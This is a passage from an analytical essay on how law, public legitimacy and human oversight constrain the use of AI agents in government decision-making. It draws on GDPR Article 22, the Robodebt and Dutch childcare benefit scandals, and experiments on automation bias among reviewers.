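Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and EU or national law that authorises it with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to governments because a national parliament can pass such a law.

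An agency can't always escape Article 22 by calling the output a recommendation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An agent that recommends refusals to officials who almost always agree might also be making automated decisions under Article 22.

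The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many of those that public bodies use for benefits, policing and asylum. An office that uses such a system must assign oversight to people who have the competence and authority to do it and who can override or stop the system. The Act doesn't require a person to make every decision. It also exempts many systems that only prepare a file or perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. Its list of high-risk uses leaves out public procurement, and Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, so neither law would do much for a company that lost a tender to a bidder chosen by an algorithm.

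Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives public bodies more time to prepare but leaves people affected by their decisions with fewer protections in the meantime.

Germany has the clearest legal limit on automated decisions. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. A rule that grants an allowance below a certain income could meet this test, but a rule that officials "may" help in cases of hardship could not, however well an AI agent judged hardship. Taxes and social benefits fall under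 separate laws, which allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Tax offices already use it.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter saying a payment of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. An official had entered information into a computer, which produced the letter from a template, and the official did not read it before it went out. Pintarich paid, but the tax office then said he still owed interest.

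In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that the tax office's letter was a decision to waive the interest. Two of three Federal Court judges disagreed. They held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and nobody at the tax office had gone through that mental process. The third judge thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automated systems. He also worried that a government could disown messages its computers sent to people.

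This worry is more serious with AI agents, which will send many more letters that no official has read. If a letter counts as a decision only when it suits the government, people can't rely on what an agent tells them. But the ruling binds the government too, because a refusal made without a mental process might also not be a decision.

Parliament can avoid the problem by passing a law. Australia's social security legislation already lets the responsible official arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and treats them as the official's own. But permission to use a computer doesn't make an unlawful calculation lawful, as Robodebt showed. Guidance on AI agents from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes human approval in advance for sensitive actions such as payments and entitlements, live supervision with the power to intervene, and checks after the event.

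| Rule | Can software decide alone? | Who can change the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| US inherently governmental functions | Unclear | Congress |
| US contracting officer's warrant | Disputed | Mostly the executive |
| White House memorandum on high-impact AI | It requires oversight but sets no general ban | The White House |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under an exception | The EU; national parliaments can authorise cases |
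| EU AI Act | It requires oversight of high-risk systems | The EU |
| Germany, section 35a | Yes, if a law permits it and no discretion is involved | The German parliament |
| Australia after *Pintarich* | Doubtful, unless a statute allows it | The Australian parliament |

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania seemed to go further than any of these countries when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. But DW reported that Diella was not on the list of 16 cabinet members that the president approved. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Diella addressed parliament in Rama's speaking time. The government nevertheless calls it Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence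 on its website.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees. They argued that only parliament could create a ministerial body (NOA, *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare*, 2025) and that Diella did not meet the conditions for being a minister. The Constitutional Court dismissed the case on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later.

The court held that the decrees were addressed to the prime minister and created no new powers or institutions, so it could not review them as it would a general rule. It also found that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers between institutions. The government won largely because Diella was a platform without legal personality, so the rules on who may be a minister did not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon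 kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes that the court did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional.

The court also discussed AI in public administration generally. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports its view that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a legal power, and that responsibility stays with the official or body that holds the power. The opposition had asked whom the police would arrest if Diella helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. On the court's reasoning, the first person to look for is the official responsible for the decision. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also wants a clear legal basis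 for such systems and a way to suspend them if someone may have tampered with the data.

Diella has so far worked mostly as an assistant on Albania's public services website, where it started in January 2025. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Its work on tenders is still mostly planned. In a 2026 speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. Diella would collect companies' details from more than 40 public registers and help with specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluation. The government says people will still make the decisions.

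It is unclear when this will begin. An undated government page, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, reports that the economy minister is aiming for autumn of the following year. In October 2026, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026) reported her promise to start that autumn. The government might be able to introduce a small first use that soon, but not the full system, which it has yet to build.

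Rama also said that tender procedures without prior notice or competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If this is right, Albania must have achieved most of the fall through changes in law and practice, without an AI minister, because the new AI system does not exist yet. Software also would not remove the need to watch the people who run it. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reported that prosecutors had put under house arrest the two heads of the agency that built Diella, in a case that includes allegations of tender-rigging. The report doesn't suggest that anyone had tampered with Diella.

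### Making AI administration open to scrutiny

The Albanian court requires oversight but doesn't say how to carry it out. Caputo has a detailed proposal for the United States. He argues that American government has repeatedly faced the same trade-off since 1887. Agencies need experts to deal with complicated technology, but judges, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what the agencies do. The legal response has been to demand more records and procedure, which make government slower and eventually harder to understand. The government recently took three years to change a single number in an air quality standard. It had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the new rule.

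Caputo hopes AI can make oversight cheaper and proposes three legal changes. The first is a dossier for every AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would record what the system does, how the agency tested it, how well it works for different groups, who is responsible for it, and what has changed since the last version. The dossier would be short for a system that sorts the post and long for one that recommends refusing disability benefits.

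Second, an agency would have to explain any update that materially changed the results. Suppose a new model approved 50% of disability claims where the old one had approved 60%. Applicants would have to meet a different standard even though the written rule had not changed. Third, courts would presume that an agency's use of AI was reasonable if independent auditors had checked it properly. A claimant could still win by finding a specific fault, such as a bias the auditors had missed.

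Auditing the system has an advantage over reviewing one decision at a time, because a correction to a shared model applies to every case. If a court corrects one of a thousand benefits officers, the other 999 carry on as before. But a model that is correct 97% of the time could pass its audit and still wrongly refuse a family a rent allowance, so the family would need an individual appeal as well.

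The rule on updates could also slow absorption more than Caputo intends. He describes the notice for a material update as lighter than the full procedure for making a rule, but also says that the existing procedure for amending rules should apply when an update changes the standard in practice. If the full procedure took four years, the average that Pahlka cites, and the length of the tasks AI can do kept doubling every four months, that length would double 12 times before the agency could install the update. Agencies would then have a strong reason to keep an old model, even one that made more mistakes.

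Caputo accepts that his proposal could become another layer of paperwork. He says it will succeed only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of agencies' work. Reusable, automated audits might achieve this. Agencies do not yet appear ready, since most high-impact systems in operation lack some of the risk information that the White House already requires.

### A president's preferences in every office

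All these rules are meant to keep AI within the authority of the officials who use it. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) describes how AI could also change who controls those officials. Under the theory of the unitary executive, which the Supreme Court increasingly accepts, the president should control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein argues that the real limit on this control has been practical, because no one can supervise nearly three million employees, and a president can have considered opinions on perhaps 20 or 30 issues.

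A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could predict his opinion on everything else. An agency could run a draft rule on wetlands or organic food labels through it and change whatever didn't match his predicted views. Staff could check a sample of the predictions with the president to keep the model accurate. Rozenshtein says this needs no technical breakthrough, and notes that the Department of Government Efficiency used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their future. He worries that AI would remove the delay and expert dissent that protect people from a president who abuses power.

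The legal side of his argument has become stronger since he made it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress stop the president from freely dismissing the heads of independent agencies. But Congress still gives many decisions to particular officials and lists what they must consider. An environmental official could not lawfully justify a wetlands rule by writing that a model had predicted the president would approve of it. The model might still shape the decision while the official gave other reasons, and a court would find that hard to detect.

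Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, predicts in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026) that a single model in the Oval Office will draw on data from every department and advise the president. Most restrictions on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which he says do not bind the president. The Constitution and laws on records and privacy still would. Government lawyers have long held that a president can't delegate certain acts, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. Nobody knows whether a president who signed whatever the model suggested would break that rule.

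### How lasting the legal limits are

Legislatures can remove many of these limits. Germany has authorised automated tax assessments and Australia automated benefit decisions, so there are precedents for the statute that a capable agent would need to do similar work. Lawmakers can also act quickly when they want to. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI took effect about eight months after the European Commission proposed it. When powerful interests object, the delay is closer to the nine years that the Interstate Commerce Commission waited.

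The limit on discretion should last longer, because lifting it would require a legislature to trust software with choices the law doesn't settle. A legislature could also automate such decisions by replacing the discretion with a rule. For example, it could scrap the power to help in cases of hardship and grant a fixed sum to anyone below a certain income. The whole scheme would then pass Germany's test, but a family just above the line would have nobody to ask for an exception. Easy automation may therefore encourage legislatures to write more rigid laws.

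Many governments will prefer a simpler solution, in which an agent does the work and an official signs. Courts have long struggled with such signatures. In 1936 the US Supreme Court considered a complaint that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed livestock dealers' charges without hearing or reading the evidence. It ruled that "the one who decides must hear", though subordinates could sift the evidence for him. When the case returned in 1941, the Court said lawyers should not have questioned the secretary about how he had studied the file. American officials must consider the evidence, but anyone challenging a decision will usually find it hard to prove that they did not.

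A signature makes a decision valid and identifies someone to hold responsible, but it is a check on mistakes only if the signer has looked for them. In the earlier planning-office example, 100 officials spent 15 minutes on each application, and ten thousand flawless newcomers could prepare 27,000 applications a day. If the officials had to sign them all, they would have less than two minutes for each file and would be blamed for errors they had no real chance of finding.

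An agency could at least measure this by recording, as Caputo suggests, how quickly officials approve an AI system's recommendations and how often they reject them. A legislature could also stop requiring signatures on routine cases, let software decide them openly, and make a named official answer for the error rate. The 100 officials could then spend 15 minutes on each of the applications that most need judgement, about 12% of the total.

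## Legitimacy and public trust

A statute can make an automated decision legally valid, but the public may still not accept it. Whether governments let agents act on their work therefore also depends on how the public responds.

Legality, legitimacy and trust do not always occur together. When a housing office refuses a family a rent allowance, the refusal is legal if a law permits it. It is legitimate if the family has good reason to accept it as binding, even though they lose by it. Trust is whether they actually accept it. People sometimes trust a dishonest office or distrust an honest one. Trust affects conversion speed more directly, because people who distrust a service can appeal, sue, withhold information or vote against the government that introduced it.

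### Where legitimacy comes from

People may have reason to accept a decision because their representatives authorised whoever made it, because the procedure was fair, or because the result was good. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy.

Better AI can add most to output legitimacy, for example by paying families the right amount within a day. It can also improve procedure by reading all the evidence and treating similar cases alike. But it can't authorise its own use, which only a legislature can do.

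Philosophers disagree about how much authorisation matters. Richard Arneson defends the view that good results are what justify political power. If he is right, a good enough AI system could in principle supply all the legitimacy a decision needs. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, replies that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, simply because he is a dictator. Lazar uses "legitimacy" for fair procedure and "authority" for the right to govern, though he notes in *Lecture I* (2024) that most political philosophers call the right to govern legitimacy.

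Public opinion seems closer to Lazar's view. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich had 572 people judge European Union decisions made by politicians, by an algorithm, or by politicians acting on an algorithm's suggestions. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), respondents consistently saw decisions made by the algorithm alone as illegitimate, but were more accepting when it advised politicians.

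AI might also help people accept decisions that go against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system that interviews people about their experience of a policy question and displays their answers alongside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, every participant saw decisions they had opposed. Those who explored the display considered the decisions more legitimate and understood the other side better. The study is small, and its participants were learning about other citizens' lives, which is different from accepting a machine's ruling. If the effect holds outside an experiment, AI could help with the bargaining that Kilian expects it to speed up least.

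### The duty to explain

Lazar argues that those who govern owe the governed an explanation. Anyone who governs has power over people who don't have the same power in return, which threatens those people's freedom, their equality and their control over their shared life. Good intentions don't remove the threat, so rulers also need fair procedures and authority from the people they rule.

Lazar then argues that authority has to be open to checking. Suppose a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter wardens at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up a wrapper. The warden can't show that anyone appointed her, so the passer-by has no more reason to obey her than any other stranger. People can check authority only if those in power can explain how they reach decisions and who makes them.

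A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rule the AI system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, and who was responsible. This doesn't require an account of every number inside the model. Lazar thinks that governments owe such explanations mainly to the public as a whole, so an agency need not explain every decision in full if it can do so when asked. Caputo's proposed dossiers would provide much of the information these explanations need.

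One reply is that existing bureaucracies explain very little. John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics of algorithms apply a double standard, since people often invent reasons for decisions they have already made. Lazar answers that an office can describe its procedure, evidence and rules without knowing what went on in an official's head. He is right that offices could do this, but they often send form letters that explain far less. An agency might explain its decisions better if it recorded each step its AI agents took, but would probably explain them worse if its supplier kept the system's workings secret.

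Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar accepts this for medicine, where trials can measure results and doctors usually want what their patients want. Bail is different, because nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Benefit claims fall in between. Auditors can check most of them, which makes an opaque system easier to tolerate, but an agency under orders to save money doesn't want what the claimant wants.

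### What survey experiments found

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 members of a British online panel descriptions of how a state might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail. Officials did the work by hand in some versions, while in others AI did it with clear benefits, and several of the AI versions included a warning about the risks.

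On a seven-point scale, trust in government averaged 3.21 when officials did the work and 3.71 when AI did it well, but the feeling of losing control over government also rose by 0.36 points. Warnings about AI in government had a much larger effect. Among respondents who read that the state had dismissed its experts and could no longer correct the AI, 82% felt a loss of control, compared with 45% when officials did the work. Trust fell below its level for human officials, and about two thirds of those who read a warning wanted less AI in government.

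Wuttke and colleagues expect "failure by success", in which early gains win support, but wider use then makes people aware of the risks. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't follow anyone over time. The warnings were also strongly worded, and one described a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No participants read about a human office that had failed as badly, so the drop in trust may partly be a reaction to bad government of any kind.

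Other experiments suggest that people will accept AI if it performs well. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 Americans choose between pairs of decision-makers with different track records. When a human and an algorithm had equally good records on average, respondents chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for pretrial release decisions and 4.3 points more often for bank loans. The algorithm would have closed the pretrial gap if the defendants it released had a crime rate eight points lower. About a third of respondents believed algorithms were both fairer and more effective in real life, and this group preferred the algorithm.

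Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, studied views on AI in welfare decisions among 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. When AI was exactly as fast and accurate as officials, British respondents preferred officials only slightly (an effect of 0.16 standard deviations). American respondents would accept 2.4 more wrongful refusals per 100 to take a week off an eight-week wait, and British respondents would accept five more to take a week off a four-week wait. In both countries, this works out to about two more wrongful refusals per 100 for each 10% cut in the wait.

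These averages hide the views of people who depend on benefits. Claimants were about six points less willing than others, on a 100-point scale, to let AI decide. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A minister who relied on a national poll could therefore misjudge how a service's users would react. Telling British respondents that they could appeal made no significant difference to their choices. A right of appeal may still make a decision more legitimate, but it may not increase trust much.

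Some studies find support for automated decisions. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* reports an experiment with over 200 British and German participants, more than 60% of whom wanted AI rather than a person to decide how to redistribute money. They still rated the AI's decisions as less fair. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) cites a survey by Natali Helberger and colleagues in which 54% of respondents expected AI to decide more fairly and 33% expected a human to.

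Comparisons with AI can also make officials look worse. In a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries, those who first thought about AI became more critical of human recruiters, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. If the same happens with officials, citizens may press governments to use more AI.

Together, the experiments suggest that people on average mildly prefer humans, though good performance can outweigh that preference, and that they react much more strongly to stories of harm. But the respondents were judging imaginary services that could not affect them. The cases in Australia and the Netherlands show how people and governments behaved when the harm was real.

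### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits according to a person's income in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the average with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and honestly claimed benefits for the rest of the year. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to have been overpaid. Unless she could produce payslips that might be years old, the government would demand the money back.

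The agency had previously made about 20,000 such checks a year. At its peak, the automated system started that many in a week. The first letters left out the helpline number. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Two mothers later told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

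The problem with the averaging rule was that social security law didn't permit it, not that it was unconstitutional, as Lazar describes it. Government lawyers had warned of this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts for the same reason. The agency didn't appeal these decisions and kept sending letters. An appeal would have risked a binding ruling. The agency stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In May 2020 the government promised refunds.

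Political consequences took longer still. Voters re-elected the government in May 2019, while the scheme was running. Labor won the next election, in 2022, and set up the royal commission. In 2023 the commission called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". The government had already agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to add A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

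The Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance in advance for most of their childcare costs, and parents had to pay the rest. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who received €10,000 but couldn't prove that she had paid the last €500 of her own share might have to return the full €10,000. A missing signature could have the same result. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. If the office decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused her an affordable repayment plan.

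From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications officials should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score, and that officials weren't told why the model had picked the high-scoring applications they checked. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the office €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

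Correction took even longer than in Australia. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of some 200 families, and one of the office's own lawyers advised it to compensate them, but it did not. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and the head of its judicial division later apologised. The courts therefore considered the rule lawful for most of this time, but it is hard to see what good reason the parents had to accept it.

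In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. His party came first in the March 2021 election, and he stayed in office. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

### What carries over to AI agents

Neither scandal involved today's AI. Robodebt used simple division and sent letters automatically. The Dutch model learned from data, but it only selected cases. The worst harm came from a rule that officials and judges applied.

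Better AI might have removed one of Robodebt's causes. The government averaged incomes partly because collecting fortnightly records from employers would have taken a lot of staff time. AI agents could have requested and read those records with little staff time. They could also have spotted the flaw in averaging, but the lawyers and the tribunal had already done so. Another accurate warning in either country might have achieved as little as McKinsey's did with HealthCare.gov, because the Australian government was counting on savings and Dutch politicians were demanding a hard line on fraud.

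A more capable agent could make a bad rule more harmful. A sympathetic official may overlook a missing signature, but an agent ordered to enforce the rule would catch every one. Both scandals also left citizens to prove that they owed nothing. If agents make it easy for a government to accuse people, it can accuse far more of them, though citizens' own agents may help them respond.

### Whether distrust slows absorption

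Distrust did little to slow either scheme. Australians were complaining publicly about Robodebt by early 2017, but it ran for almost three more years. The people it harmed were a minority with little money or influence, and if Dong and colleagues are right, other voters would have struggled to see the matter as those people did. When courts and politicians finally acted, they reversed the scheme completely, and Australia had to repay the money collected.

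The Australian agency abandoned averaging in 2019–20 but kept using automation elsewhere. In its annual report for that year, quoted by Dong and colleagues, the agency said it had automated most claims and processed 1.3 million applications for unemployment benefit in 55 days, a number that would normally take two and a half years. The pandemic had made speed urgent, and this time automation was helping to pay people rather than pursue them for debts. The Dutch government responded to its scandal partly with a public register of algorithms, which gives agencies more paperwork but doesn't stop them from using the systems.

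Public distrust can block a system before it is adopted if the question goes to a vote. Bansak and Paulson report that in 2020 Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after opponents spent roughly $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the algorithms as discriminatory. Bail companies, which stood to lose their business, paid for much of the campaign. Many counties that already used risk scores kept using them despite the vote.

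On this evidence, distrust more often reverses absorption after a scandal than slows it beforehand. But the evidence is biased, because no royal commission investigates a plan that officials quietly drop for fear of the public. Holding back is also risky. Bullock and colleagues warn that a state could lose legitimacy if private groups with powerful AI become much more capable than it is.

Governments could face larger reversals once AI agents are common. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that people who lose trust in one agency's AI also lose trust in AI at other agencies. Ending Robodebt meant stopping one way of calculating debts. If a single model handled taxes, benefits and permits, a scandal in one office could force the government to suspend the model in all of them, perhaps after laying off the staff who used to do the work.

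## Human oversight when agents outpace reviewers

Governments usually try to prevent scandals like these by promising that a person will check the AI's work. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American government. If a person must check each decision before an agent acts, the fourth premise fails wherever there are too few reviewers.

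Suppose a benefits agency uses agents to decide 10,000 claims a day, and a proper check takes six minutes. Checking every claim would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 reviewers working eight hours each. If the agency had 50 reviewers and insisted on full review, it could decide only 4,000 claims a day, and agentic flooding would make the shortage of reviewers worse.

The agency could instead check a random 5% of claims, which would take six or seven people. But if the agents get 1% of claims wrong, they will make 100 mistakes a day, and the sample will contain only about five of them. The other 95 or so claimants will get a wrong decision that nobody has reviewed.

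Better agents would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes would be harder to find. At an error rate of 0.1%, each of the 125 reviewers would come across a mistake about once every 12 or 13 working days, after reading roughly a thousand correct files, and few people could stay alert for that long.

### What each kind of check can catch

An agency can approve each action before the agent takes it, check a sample, monitor the system for anomalies, or audit its work afterwards.

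| Form of oversight | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A single mistake, before it does harm | Mistakes the reviewer lacks the time or information to see |
| Sampling | The error rate and common faults | Most individual mistakes and rare faults |
| Monitoring for anomalies | Sudden changes, such as a jump in refusals | Faults present from the first day |
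| Auditing afterwards | Unlawful rules and unequal treatment of groups | Nothing in principle, but the harm has already happened |

Human approval is poorly suited to agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the usual models of human oversight were developed for systems that give a person one output, such as a risk score. An agent may take 20 actions before it decides a claim. If a person spent a minute approving each action, the agency would need 417 reviewers. If the reviewer saw only the final decision, the agent might already have written to the claimant's employer or changed an address in the records. A sensible compromise is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

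Reviewing a 5% sample of claims is much better for measuring mistakes than for preventing them. Over 20 working days, reviewers would find about 100 mistakes, enough to show whether the error rate was nearer 1% or 2%. But if a fault affected one claim a day, there would be a 36% chance that none of the affected claims was sampled in that time.

Reviewers would find more mistakes if they checked the doubtful cases first. If the 500 claims they chose were ten times as likely as average to be wrong, they would see 50 of the day's 100 mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public bodies can test AI, argues that oversight by even competent reviewers depends partly on which outputs reach them. Its small experiment used scores taken from a model to choose which cases to send to a person, but did not establish that the scores measured the model's confidence in its final answer. An agency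 would still need some random checks to find the mistakes its agents are sure about.

Monitoring works only if someone regards the anomaly as a problem. Any monitor would have noticed that Robodebt raised the number of income checks about fiftyfold, but officials had intended the increase. Audits can find deeper faults, but Michigan's review exposed false fraud findings by its unemployment system only after the state had accused the claimants.

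### How often reviewers notice

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, makes this unlikely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice was right three quarters of the time. Participants overrode only 35–44% of the wrong advice, depending on how the screen presented it, and they also overrode 23–32% of the right advice. Richer displays did not help them tell good advice from bad.

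The second figure matters a great deal when the AI is usually right. Suppose the agency's 125 reviewers corrected 40 of the 100 mistakes and wrongly changed 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions. They would remove 40 mistakes and add 99, so full review would raise the total from 100 to 159. Trained officials may do much better than the people in the experiment, but they would have to be very accurate to improve on an agent that is right 99% of the time.

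The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work, and those who liked AI also corrected fewer.

Training may make reviewers less prone to automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias, but fewer than half of those invited took part, and the study can't prove that military education made the difference.

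Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for agents, reviewers will become less watchful as the agents improve. Rejecting correct output can be just as serious. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS *Vincennes*'s combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

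The evidence on whether public officials defer too much to algorithms is mixed. Dutch experiments, including one with civil servants, found no general automation bias. But in one experiment, members of the public were more likely to accept an unfavorable prediction about a teacher if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them wary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. So an agency can't assume its reviewers will trust the AI too much or too little without testing them.

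### False assurance

Many laws require human review without any such test. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The requirement still makes governments feel safe adopting faulty algorithms, and it lets agencies and suppliers blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

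Before the agency could adopt an algorithm, Green would require it to explain why the algorithm suited the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight worked. The public would also have a chance to review and approve the plan beforehand. This would slow adoption, but it would spare an agency the cost of hiring 125 people for a check that fails.

A later experiment by European Commission researchers supports Green's first point. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between applicants. Some had help from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate, but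 the professionals followed both AIs equally often. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A benefits officer whose agency wants to save money may feel the same pressure.

The best evidence on the other side comes from American child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers decided which families to investigate. For some cases, the teams could consult an algorithm's score of the risk that a child would later enter foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children in those cases, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better with it than the algorithm would have done alone. Testing the algorithm alone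 was not legally or practically possible.

Those social workers had advantages that the reviewers of 10,000 claims would lack. About five people discussed each case, they had information that the algorithm did not use, and they made the decision themselves instead of approving one. If five people spent six minutes on each of the agency's claims, the agency would need a staff of 625. The trial shows that human judgement can add a lot to an algorithm, but it gives little support for having a person sign off on an agent's finished work. An agency that ran a similar trial and got a similar result would have the kind of evidence Green asks for.

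Working conditions can also push reviewers towards agreement. A participant in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raised this concern about Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. According to the public register, caseworkers make the final decision, but the register cannot show whether they are short of time, or whether they must write a report for quality staff to check each time they disagree. Nobody measured these pressures, but if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes half an hour, a tired official will agree too often. Caputo suggests that officials give written reasons in the highest-stakes cases whichever way they decide, which would make the effort more equal.

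### When there are too few people

Some agencies may not have enough staff for even weak review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". Will reports that he blamed cuts to staff and contract support. He wanted agents to do the work and then report back.

Rojas proposed giving each agent a narrow job and as few permissions as possible. An agent could run without a person only if the agency managed risk well, had analysed its networks and had a protected zone between its internal systems and the outside world. Software would then monitor the tools and networks continuously. He also wanted better products from suppliers and regulation of AI development.

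Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that he favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared the situation to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over is still responsible for the consequences. He and Rojas were partly answering different questions. Rojas was talking about what his department could staff, and Phogat about responsibility, which an agency keeps even when it has no one to watch the agent.

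Rojas's limits would reduce the damage an agent could do, but they would leave many wrong decisions undetected. Network monitoring might reveal that an agent had opened files it didn't need, but not that it had misread a farmer's income and refused her a loan. The limits also rule out giving agents administrator access, which the argument depends on.

### Oversight that continues after approval

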